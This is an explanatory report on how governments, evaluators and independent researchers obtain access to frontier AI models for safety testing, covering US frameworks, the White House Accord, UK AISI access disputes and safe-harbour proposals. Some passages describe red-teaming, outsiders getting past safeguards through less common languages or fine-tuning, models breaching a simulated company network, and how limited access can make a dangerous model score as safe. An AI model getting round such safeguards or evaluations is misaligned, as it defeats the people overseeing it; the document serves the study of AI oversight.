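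Officials presented the framework to leading companies at the White House on 4 August and decided not to publish it, so outsiders know about it mostly from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the framework covers closed models that show state-of-the-art capabilities and present national-security risks, but that a person familiar with the briefing said nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. Officials from several parts of the administration would review it, rather than a single agency.

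During the review, the government would hold the model in a high-security environment and log who used it. Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models", which Nolan took to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, this is stricter than anything in the 2023 documents, because companies often use a model internally for some time before they release it. But "employees" might also mean government staff, and the question can't be settled without the text.

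The framework appears not to cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This omission has little effect on independent researchers, who can already examine those models in detail. It matters more for national security, because open-weight Chinese models are among those that most worry policymakers in Washington, according to Nolan.

There is a good argument for keeping the benchmark itself secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass, or to fail just below the threshold, and some tests may describe real weaknesses in software. The argument for keeping definitions and procedures secret is much weaker. An outsider can't tell whether a developer has followed rules that the outsider hasn't seen. As Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable rules, put it, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't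 work." A developer that wasn't at the briefing also may not know whether its model is covered.

Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that in September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

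### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a text of a page or two. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but didn't sign, although both companies had made the 2023 commitments.

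The signatories agreed to four layers of "controls and audits". Each company would monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as people intend), particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team would check that the monitoring worked, and an independent committee of the board would oversee the arrangement.

The remaining layer involves outsiders. In a clause quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, companies agree to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who would assess whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

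Such an audit is narrower than testing a model. An auditor could confirm that a company's alarm system works as designed without sending the model a single prompt, and the clause doesn't require anyone to assess whether the design is right. The audit could still go deeper than red teaming in some respects, because a serious auditor would need logs, internal documents and conversations with staff, which evaluators rarely get. How much the auditor could check would depend on what the company agreed to show.

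The accord leaves most of that undefined. "Independent" might exclude a firm that sells the developer other services, or only the developer's own subsidiaries. None of the four clauses sets a level of access, a length of time or a right to publish. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. Instead, the companies will meet to develop standards themselves. Evaluators told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that no established standards exist for how they work with companies or what their reports must contain.

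The auditor's reports go to the board committee. The signatories made no promise in the four layers to publish them, but the companies behind the 2023 commitments agreed to publish the results of adversarial tests. A company could therefore receive a damning audit, deal with it privately and remain within the accord. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", currently has no legal force. Its text states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

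The administration has since added some dates. According to the Czech newspaper report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz), Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in October to coordinate federal work on AI, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will also "aim" to meet by 31 January. The deadlines make missed promises easier to spot, but auditors could start work a month before the companies have settled the minimum standards for the controls being audited.

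### From public reports to classified tests

| Document | Who gets in? | To what? | When, and for how long? | On what terms of publication? | What follows a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Experts the company picks; other outsiders through bounties | Unspecified | Each major public release in scope; no set period | The company publishes its own report, with adversarial test results | No legal penalty in the text |
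| Biden's executive order, October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | Nobody; the government receives reports | Information on training, security and red-team results | While the duty lasted | Reports go to the government | Breach of a legal duty |
| NTIA report, March 2024 | Researchers, auditors, red teams and affected groups | Depends on the question, from outputs to parts of the model | Unspecified | Controls on sharing sensitive information | Nothing; the report is advice |
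| Executive order, June 2026 | The government, then jointly chosen partners | Models above a threshold of hacking ability | Up to 30 days before release to partners | Classified benchmark; assessments shared "as appropriate" | No legal penalty |
| Framework, August 2026 (from press reports) | Officials from several agencies | Closed models close to launch | Up to 30 days | Framework itself unpublished | No known penalty |
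| White House Accord, September 2026 | An outside auditor or evaluator | The company's controls and monitoring | No set period; companies later agreed to hire by 31 December 2026 | Reports go to a board committee | No legal penalty |

National security was part of the American approach from the start. The 2023 commitments put biological and cyber risks at the top of the list for red teaming, and Biden's reporting duty was based on a defence law. But the early documents also covered discrimination and privacy, and the results were meant partly for the public. By 2026 the NSA director was deciding which models mattered, using a secret test of one kind of ability. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act, objected that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

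New model capabilities explain part of the change. The NSA understands the risks of a model that can find flaws in banking software better than a university does, and publishing every flaw the model finds would be reckless. This justifies giving security agencies early access, but it doesn't explain why the 2026 documents offer so little access to anyone else. A government can run classified hacking tests and still ask companies to let academics study bias.

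The biology tester's best option now is to join a government team or the staff of an auditor that a company has hired, though the June order doesn't cover his subject. The researcher who wants to know whether training encouraged deception has a slightly better chance than in 2023, because the accord covers monitoring of alignment during training and an auditor might ask to see the records. The bias researcher is worse off, because the June order's provisions on frontier models and the accord's four layers don't mention her subject. The federal promises most useful to her are still the ones that companies made in July 2023.

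## Have the government testing institutes received the models they were promised?

The institutes have often received the models they were promised, but it is hard to say how often because no public list shows which models they requested and received. By April 2024, three of the four biggest developers had reportedly released models without letting UK AISI test them first. Access then became fairly routine until September 2026, when Anthropic released a model without sharing it and the White House reportedly asked two companies to hold others back. The American institute has signed agreements with five developers, but it has stopped publishing its findings.

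### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

In June 2023, five months before the summit, Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the British government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was unclear what the companies had promised to share.

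The larger announcement came on 2 November, the summit's second day. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) described a "landmark agreement" in which governments and companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had.

The text that the government published that day is much weaker. In the chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), the companies and governments "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models and acknowledged the need to assess new models' risks rigorously before and after deployment. But no company promised to hand over a model, and the statement gives no date, duration or form of access.

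The statement also gave home governments the leading role. Governments recognised a growing responsibility to ensure that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", in collaboration with other governments "as appropriate". As with the later Seoul commitments, the home government was mostly the US government. A separate clause preserved governments' right to protect their citizens from models deployed in their territory, so Britain had grounds for asking to test American models, but much weaker grounds for asking to test them first.

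Ministers kept to the stronger version. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, told a committee of MPs that Britain had secured a "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing", according to a transcript on the UK Parliament website. The companies were more careful. In the UK government's press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic praised the new institute, and Amodei looked forward to "partnering closely" with it, but neither promised to submit a model.

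Accounts differ on which companies made the promise. The chair's statement lists ten, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately. Computer Weekly later reported that four developers had agreed to testing. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, names five: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta. It also dates the agreements to September 2023, which is almost certainly a mistake, because its source is a newspaper article about the November summit and the institute that supposedly secured the agreements didn't exist in September.

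### The dispute of April 2024

On 26 April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had released new models without giving UK AISI access beforehand. Only Google DeepMind had let the institute test a model before deployment. Anthropic had released Claude 3 without setting aside time for British testing. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, summarised the report in its newsletter and called Claude 3 the most powerful model then available to the public.

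A few weeks later, *Safety first?*, from the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, said the three developers had failed to provide "requested" access. If that is right, UK AISI had asked for access and not received it. But the institute was relying on recent press coverage, so its account doesn't independently confirm Politico's story.

The companies gave several reasons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before deployment "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that, as an American company, Meta should only have to comply with American regulations. Unnamed people at the companies worried that testing might leak trade secrets or delay releases. Harrington and Vermeulen cite reports of two further concerns: that access for Britain would set a precedent for other countries, and that the institute hadn't explained how it would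 run its tests, how long they would take or how it would give feedback.

The complaint about procedure was reasonable, since the institute was less than six months old and a company can't plan a launch around a test of unknown length. It was also the easiest to fix. No improvement in the institute's methods could have answered Meta's objection. That objection was odd for a company listed in the November statement, although the statement's emphasis on home governments gives it some support.

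The companies probably agreed informally to something like what Sunak described, and three of them then didn't do it. They didn't breach any published text, because the published text didn't require anything of them. Readers of the newsletter argued in the comments about whether the three had broken a promise. One suspected that there had never been an agreement beyond the summit's vague session on testing. Another pointed out that Sunak had publicly announced an agreement and that the companies, when Politico asked them about it, had explained their difficulties without denying that it existed. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) adds a little more evidence for some kind of understanding. It reports that Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who represented civil society at the summit and was wary of the companies' power, praised the "pre-deployment testing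 commitments" at the time.

Anthropic let UK AISI test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch in June 2024, although Clark had found such testing very difficult in April. The institute shared the results with its American counterpart under a partnership that the two governments had announced that April. Harrington and Vermeulen mention a similar test of Google's Gemini. They describe both as "some tests", and it isn't clear how long the institute had to run them.

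### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, signed its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported that the institute would receive "major new models" from each company before and after public release, and would work with the companies on evaluating models and reducing risks. It would also work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

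These were memorandums of understanding, documents that usually record what the parties intend without binding them as a contract would. Even so, they were a clear improvement on Bletchley. Each named a company, and each committed that company to giving access before release. Clark, by now more enthusiastic, said that the collaboration would help "rigorously test our models before widespread deployment". (A company could keep to that wording and still give a model to selected customers before the testers saw it.)

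CAISI had also approached Meta that August, according to Harrington and Vermeulen. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* put the total number of developers with agreements at five, and Meta was not among them.

By then, CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, but only "some" were of unreleased models. Anyone can evaluate a model that is already on sale, so the total doesn't show how often developers kept their promise of early access. An outsider would need to know how many major models the companies released over the same period and how many of those CAISI received before release.

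The public descriptions leave out most of the other terms too. They don't define a "major" model, which matters when companies release several versions a year. They don't give a minimum number of days, or explain whether testers can examine a model's internals, who decides what CAISI may publish, or how a company can withdraw. CAISI has since renegotiated the 2024 agreements, but the changes aren't public. The executive order of June 2026 gives developers another voluntary route, through the security agencies, and it is unclear how the two routes relate.

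CAISI has become less stable. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name Britain's AI Security Institute was using by 12 October 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now acting director. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

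The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Outsiders will struggle to tell who is right while the reports stay private, and the public may learn nothing about the models even if developers provide every one the centre requests.

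### What testers get, and what they have found

Both institutes get access that ordinary customers can't buy. Developers give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, and UK AISI has tested models with their safeguards disabled. The biology tester in the earlier example needed this kind of access. The agreements also allow CAISI to test in classified settings, where it can use threat information that it couldn't show a private evaluator.

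UK AISI used this access in a December 2026 test of whether models could break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. SpecterOps, an American security firm, helped AISI build the network, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defence agency, helped review its security design. Earlier tests of this kind often had a planted route for the attacker to find, but Zero Energy had none. The models began with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to take control of the research department's Windows systems by recovering the scrambled form of an administrator's password.

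OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed on UK AISI's hardened cyber range, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models had to form hypotheses about the network's defences, design experiments and repair their own tools, which UK AISI hadn't seen in its earlier simulations.

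The institute acknowledged that nobody was watching the network and responding to the attack, that it had turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and that a badly configured router gave the models an easier start than intended. These limits mean the result doesn't show that the models could break into any well-defended company. But the NCSC considered it important enough to tell British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. A private evaluator might have found the same thing, but it wouldn't have had a national agency on hand to act on the finding.

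Less detail has been published about what developers have fixed. Brundage and colleagues credited both institutes with finding problems that companies corrected before release, and Xander Davies of UK AISI has described companies working on the weaknesses his team reports. Citing the annual report of the government department that runs UK AISI, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has found "dozens of vulnerabilities" by testing models before deployment. Most of this evidence comes from testers or people who work closely with them, but it is believable because a developer would rather learn about a flaw from a discreet government tester than from a criminal. The count of vulnerabilities doesn't show how serious they were or how many the companies fixed before launch.

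Some of the UK AI Security Institute's useful work doesn't depend on early access, and could continue even if every developer stopped sharing its unreleased models. For example, the institute has compared the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

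### September and October 2026

The most serious known interruption in British access to AI models since 2024 at first involved a single model. Three weeks later, the press learned of a wider problem.

- 1 September: Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the company announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access at home and abroad.

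- Later that month: Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute didn't have the model. The institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had it, The Indian Express reported. De Zoete wrote that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

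- 22 September: Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, recounts.

- 24 September: Politico, citing unnamed sources, reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share their new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them.

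- 25 September: An unnamed British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, whose article appeared in Business Standard.

- 11 October: The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* relayed the newspaper's account that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied for the change.

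- 12 October: Narayan made his public statement that UK AISI was testing the latest models.

Only part of this is on the record. Anthropic and the institute both made clear that Britain didn't have Mythos 5.1, de Zoete confirmed the test of Astra, and Narayan confirmed that testing of new models was under way in October. Everything known about the White House request, including the reason for it and its withdrawal, comes from unnamed sources.

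The request probably happened. Bloomberg confirmed it independently, and the British government did not deny it, replying that UK AISI "continues to work closely" with the American government, OpenAI and Anthropic. But OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, as did Anthropic to Politico, and the White House didn't reply to Bloomberg's questions. British ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

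It is less certain that the request explains why Britain didn't get Mythos 5.1. LBC presented it as the cause, but Politico wrote only that Anthropic "appears" to have gone along with the request, and Bloomberg had earlier reported that the company gave no explanation. Earlier in 2026, the American government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, and Anthropic's announcement mentioned coordination with the government, so official pressure is the most likely explanation. If so, the episode is weak evidence about Anthropic's willingness to work with British testers.

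A senior American official explained the request to Politico by pointing out that the developers are American, and said the government had applied the same policy to "every new frontier model". Meta's spokesperson had made much the same argument in 2024. The claim about "every" model is hard to reconcile with Astra, unless American authorities tested that model first and finished early enough for UK AISI to test it before release.

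That possibility matters because the White House reportedly wanted to delay Britain's access, which is less drastic than denying it. Kelly's opening line, that UK AISI "won't be granted access" to the new models, goes further than the reports support. But if the American review ends on launch day, British testers can study the model only when it is too late to influence its release. All three models launched on 22 September were already out when the request became public.

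(UK AISI had also paused its own highest-risk cyber tests after an incident in August, and it resumed most of its evaluations only around 1 October, according to AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).)

#### How long did it last?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that Britain regained access "after 17 days". That is the time between two newspaper reports, Politico's on 24 September and the Telegraph's on 11 October. The publication dates don't show when the White House made its request or changed its mind.

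The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1. The Telegraph's report came 40 days after the model's release, and a tester with early access would have received the model before 1 September. The gap may have been longer than 40 days, because the reversal only allowed companies to share their models. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), carrying a Reuters report, reported that developers could now give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration, but it didn't report that any had done so.

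Narayan's statement doesn't settle this either. The one model he named, Gemini 4 Argon, came from Google, and the reports about the White House request concerned two other companies. His confidence that "we will be able to test" the latest models also sounds as though some had yet to arrive. The Zero Energy results show that UK AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards disabled by the start of December, so its work with OpenAI continued. They don't show whether it received the model before release, and they don't cover Anthropic's models.

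### How reliable is the access?

Since mid-2024, government testers have had fairly dependable access to models from the developers that chose to work with them. OpenAI and Anthropic had both released models without British testing, but they later began sharing models before launch, though no law required it. The institutes' skill probably helped. In 2024, some companies complained that they didn't know how UK AISI ran its tests. The same companies later gave it models with the safeguards removed, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought it incompetent.

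Not every missed model is a failure. De Zoete wrote that UK AISI tests "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", which is a more modest aim than testing everything. If Mythos 5.1 was only a small improvement on a model that Britain already knew well, missing it may not have mattered much. But testers can't be sure how big an improvement is until they have tested it. And the developer or a foreign government decided whether UK AISI would test Mythos 5.1, when UK AISI should have made that decision itself.

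Access was interrupted in 2024 because the companies were reluctant, and better relationships largely solved the problem. In 2026 the American government's involvement interrupted access even though at least one of the companies had worked with UK AISI for two years. UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model, so a British minister lobbied Washington. The lobbying seems to have worked, but it depended on the goodwill of an administration that could make the same request again.

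The American centre is in a stronger position because the developers are based in its country and its government can put pressure on them. But outsiders can see little of its work. The agreements are unpublished and the reports have stopped, so a developer could hand over a model two days before launch, or withhold one altogether, and outsiders might never find out.

The simplest remedy would be a public record showing, for each model, when testers received it, which version they got, how long they had and when it was released. The British government suggested something close to this in its October 2023 paper. Such a record would reveal few trade secrets and wouldn't require a new law. Without a record, the public learns that testers have missed a model only when someone talks to a journalist or, as with Mythos 5.1, when the institute's director has to explain it to Parliament.

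## What access do independent researchers and outside evaluators get?

Independent researchers mostly get the same access as any paying customer, sometimes at a discount. Evaluators under contract can often test a model before release, and some get versions without safeguards. But they usually have days rather than weeks for testing, and they usually learn little about how the developer built the model.

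### Six developers in 2024

The best baseline for independent researchers' access is the Mozilla-supported study by Harrington and Vermeulen, which compares OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney. Harrington and Vermeulen read the companies' policies and interviewed researchers, mostly in March and April 2024, then updated the comparison that August. They left out Meta because anyone could download its Llama 2 model and test it on their own computers.

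Researchers normally pay for each prompt, so large tests are expensive. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere ran programmes that gave approved researchers free or cheaper access. Anthropic's offered $1,000 of API credits. Google had no such programme, and Midjourney banned automated use altogether, which rules out most statistical testing. (The study's main text says that Inflection had a programme, but its annex says that it didn't.)

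Some companies also gave credits through NAIRR, the US pool of research computing. OpenAI donated up to $1.25 million, of which $1 million was for research on safety, evaluation and AI's effects on society. Microsoft donated $20 million in computing credits, along with access to models including GPT-4. Anthropic's donation supported ten climate change researchers, who couldn't use it to evaluate Claude. Without credits like these, a university team that lacks a large grant may be unable to run a study.

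The most generous access came in 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention, where OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere let 2,244 people attack their models. The access ended with the convention. The companies set high limits on the number of prompts and agreed not to ban anyone for inappropriate ones. Participants worked on secure laptops and had a process for reporting what they found. Developers can evidently let strangers attack a model without suspending them, at least when the developers control the setting.

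In ordinary use, all six companies prohibited harmful content, and all but Cohere described some monitoring of users. Harrington and Vermeulen could confirm an appeals process for suspended users only at OpenAI and Inflection.

Some companies made experiments easier to repeat. Google offered fixed versions of Gemini and announced when it would withdraw them, and Cohere explained how researchers could check which version they were using. But a fixed model doesn't make an experiment repeatable if the developer changes the software around it. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E and Google's Gemini both had a filter that added words to users' prompts to make pictures of people more diverse. Someone studying bias in those pictures would have measured the combined effect of the model and the added words.

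Through most of the APIs, researchers could send prompts and fine-tune models. OpenAI also showed the scores for the five most likely next tokens. But researchers often couldn't access the base model (the version before safety training) or test the filters separately. None of the leading developers shared training data, so outsiders can't check it for harmful material. When outsiders examined LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train image generators, they found racist material and images of child sexual abuse.

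The developers also chose who got into their programmes. Applicants had to submit a research plan, and OpenAI and Cohere listed the subjects that interested them most. Harrington and Vermeulen worry that companies will favour work that doesn't threaten them commercially. They show that a company could do this, but not that one did. Evidence would be hard to find, because OpenAI didn't reply to unsuccessful applicants.

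Some of these findings still held more than a year later. *Frontier AI Auditing* reported that most testers in December 2025 had no more access than ordinary users. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no frontier developer that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than general information about its training data, and independent researchers are unlikely to have received more. Companies can change their credits, waiting times and appeals procedures at any time, so the details given here for those describe August 2024 only.

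### When honest testing breaks the rules

Developers forbid customers from using a model to produce hateful, violent or otherwise harmful material. Safety researchers have to try to produce that material to find out whether the model will, and to the developer their prompts look the same as a criminal's.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts used for public-interest research. The paper omits most of the details to protect the suspended researchers' anonymity, so readers can't judge whether those researchers had behaved reasonably. Harrington and Vermeulen repeat the finding but rely mainly on the same paper.

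In one public case, Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors, helped to show that Midjourney's model would produce images very close to copyrighted ones. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. The company gave no refunds and also banned credit cards and email addresses, which made replacing a suspended account expensive and difficult. In its terms of service, Midjourney warned that if users knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

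Suspensions seem to have been fairly rare, and Longpre and colleagues describe enforcement at OpenAI as often lax. But a researcher who loses an account may also lose every other project that depends on it. According to the paper, some researchers therefore choose safer subjects, and others wait to see what happens to those who go first. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, so it can't show how common the fear is. It could understate the problem, because it leaves out people who were too worried to start.

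The legal risk is harder to assess. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, lets companies sue people who use a computer without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get around technical protections. Harrington and Vermeulen think that someone who only sends prompts through their own account has arguably only broken the terms of service. The Supreme Court's 2021 ruling supports them, since it made liability depend on whether a person was entitled to enter a system, not on why they did so. But the courts hadn't settled how the law applies to a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. OpenAI had also argued, in defending a copyright suit by the New York Times, that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

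#### The proposed protections

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue over good-faith research, would treat it as authorised under anti-hacking law, and would waive any terms of service that forbid it. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would reinstate any it suspended unfairly. In return, researchers would test only the permitted systems, protect other people's data, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

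A company can't promise researchers immunity from prosecution. Generating certain images is a crime in some places whatever the purpose, so the paper recommends that governments publish guidance or protections of their own.

The promises would also depend on who decides what counts as good faith. Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for security research, but both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this. A company with that power could respond to an embarrassing study by deciding that the researchers had acted in bad faith. The paper's most important condition is that developers give up that power.

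Developers would still need some way to tell researchers from criminals. The paper suggests that universities, non-profits or NAIRR could vet researchers and give them access through the organisation's own API key. The organisation would be responsible for any misuse of that key. Meta had used the University of Michigan as a similar intermediary for social media data. The paper acknowledges that this could fail if developers accept only a few partners or leave out their critics. A developer that didn't want to share control could instead offer an open appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers.

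One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Under the paper's proposal, protection depends on how people behave, so someone who hid a flaw or used it to cause harm would lose it. That works for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for suspensions, because a company may have to act before it knows who it is dealing with. The proposal is harder to accept for models that can find flaws in much of the world's software than it was in 2024.

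#### Who has adopted them?

OpenAI went furthest at the time. After reading an early draft, it extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the authors found the scope somewhat unclear. Cohere let researchers attack its model if they reported their findings, but made no explicit legal promise, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a shorter account by eight of the same authors.

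Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made the argument to American policymakers that June in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. They pointed out that Congress encouraged companies to protect security researchers but not people studying AI safety. The following February, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

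HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounty schemes for other companies, launched a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI testing in January 2026. CyberScoop reported that it builds on a 2022 Justice Department policy against prosecuting good-faith security researchers, and extends the idea to AI safety and unintended model behaviour. Standard terms would save researchers from comparing every company's rules, but they protect researchers only at companies that adopt them.

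Developers have treated reports of security flaws differently from reports of bad behaviour by a model. In 2024 OpenAI paid for reports of security flaws and promised not to sue the people who found them. For reports of biased or dangerous answers, it offered a feedback form with no reward and no clear legal protection. Google's bounty covered attacks such as extracting training data, but Google directed reports of prompts that produced prohibited content to a separate channel. On its security page, OpenAI welcomes "hackers acting in good faith" and invites them to report "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws". A researcher who found that a hiring model marked down certain names might not know whether this invitation covered her.

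### One university team, from application to publication

Suppose the bias researcher from the earlier example now leads a small university team. The team wants to compare the scores a model gives to 5,000 pairs of job applications and test whether users can get it to write abusive rejection letters. Under the policies that Harrington and Vermeulen recorded in August 2024, a developer could stop or damage the project at each of these stages.

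1. Choosing a model. If the team picks Google's, it must pay full price. If it picks Midjourney's, it can't automate the tests.

2. Applying for credits. The team sends in its plan and its members' details. Anthropic reviews applications on the first Monday of each month, while OpenAI takes four to six weeks. Either can say no, and the team may never learn why.

3. Designing the study. A grant of $1,000 covers 10,000 applications at up to ten cents each. If the team wants to run every application ten times, to allow for chance, it can spend only one cent per prompt. Anthropic's credits also exclude fine-tuning, so the team has to drop any experiment that needs it.

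4. Testing. The job applications cause no trouble, but the attempts to produce abusive letters break the usage policy, and Anthropic's programme gives no exemption from it. A suspension would end both halves of the study.

5. Appealing. OpenAI and Inflection have a process. Elsewhere the team may have to email whoever it can find and hope for a reply.

6. Repeating the results. The developer may withdraw the model or change its filters before the team has finished. The team can publish what it has, but nobody can check it on the same system.

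7. Reporting the flaw. If the developer asks for time to fix the problem, the team may have to wait about 90 days, during which employers go on using the model.

8. Publishing. The team hasn't signed an evaluator's contract, so the developer normally has no right to edit the paper. It could still threaten legal action or close the team's account, which would prevent any follow-up.

The team could pay the commercial price instead of applying for credits, though some developers also ask paying customers to explain what they want the API for. It could avoid nearly all the other obstacles by testing a downloaded model. That is one reason so much research of this kind used Meta's Llama models, but a finding about Llama doesn't show how a closed model treats job applicants.

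Outside researchers have still produced important results with ordinary access. Longpre and colleagues list studies in which outsiders got past safeguards by using less common languages, and others in which they removed a model's safety training undetected through the developer's fine-tuning service. Developers could then work on these weaknesses, which their own staff may have missed.

### What evaluators receive

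Evaluators and invited experts avoid many of these obstacles because the developer wants them there. OpenAI gave about 50 outside researchers early versions of GPT-4. It acknowledged that this group leaned towards academics from the US, Canada and the UK, and later set up a paid network of testers with a wider range of subjects and nationalities. Anthropic hired specialists in biosecurity, child safety and elections, and worked with a Singaporean agency on tests in English, Tamil, Mandarin and Malay. The companies expected strict confidentiality in exchange.

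In a more recent review of published reports from developers and evaluators, Charnock and colleagues found that some evaluators had begun to get more time and to see models' reasoning traces, but access remained inconsistent. Evaluators could usually send prompts and read the answers, but not examine a model's internals. According to the paper, no outside evaluator had yet tried full white-box access on a closed model. The review was based on public documents, so some evaluators may have had better access than they reported.

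Evaluators also receive little information. When METR tested one of OpenAI's models, the company confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. That confirmation was useful, but less informative than seeing the results would have been. Government testers have received more. OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters, along with details of how the safeguards worked and where they were known to fail.

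#### How limited access can make a dangerous model look safe

In a hypothetical case, a company's policy requires extra security for any model that can complete more than 40 of 100 hacking tasks. The company gives an evaluator one week with the version it plans to sell. The model refuses 45 tasks, a filter blocks another 20, and the model completes 12 of the 35 it attempts. The evaluator reports a score of 12, and the company releases the model without the extra security.

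If the evaluator had received a version without refusals or filters, the model would have attempted the other 65 tasks too. Suppose it completes 20 of them, which brings the score to 32. The evaluator then reads the reasoning traces and finds that a broken tool in the test software caused 15 of the failures. Fixing the tool and rerunning those tasks takes another two weeks, and the model completes 11 of the 15. The score is now 43, above the company's limit, although the model is no more capable than in the first week. Fine-tuning might raise the score further.

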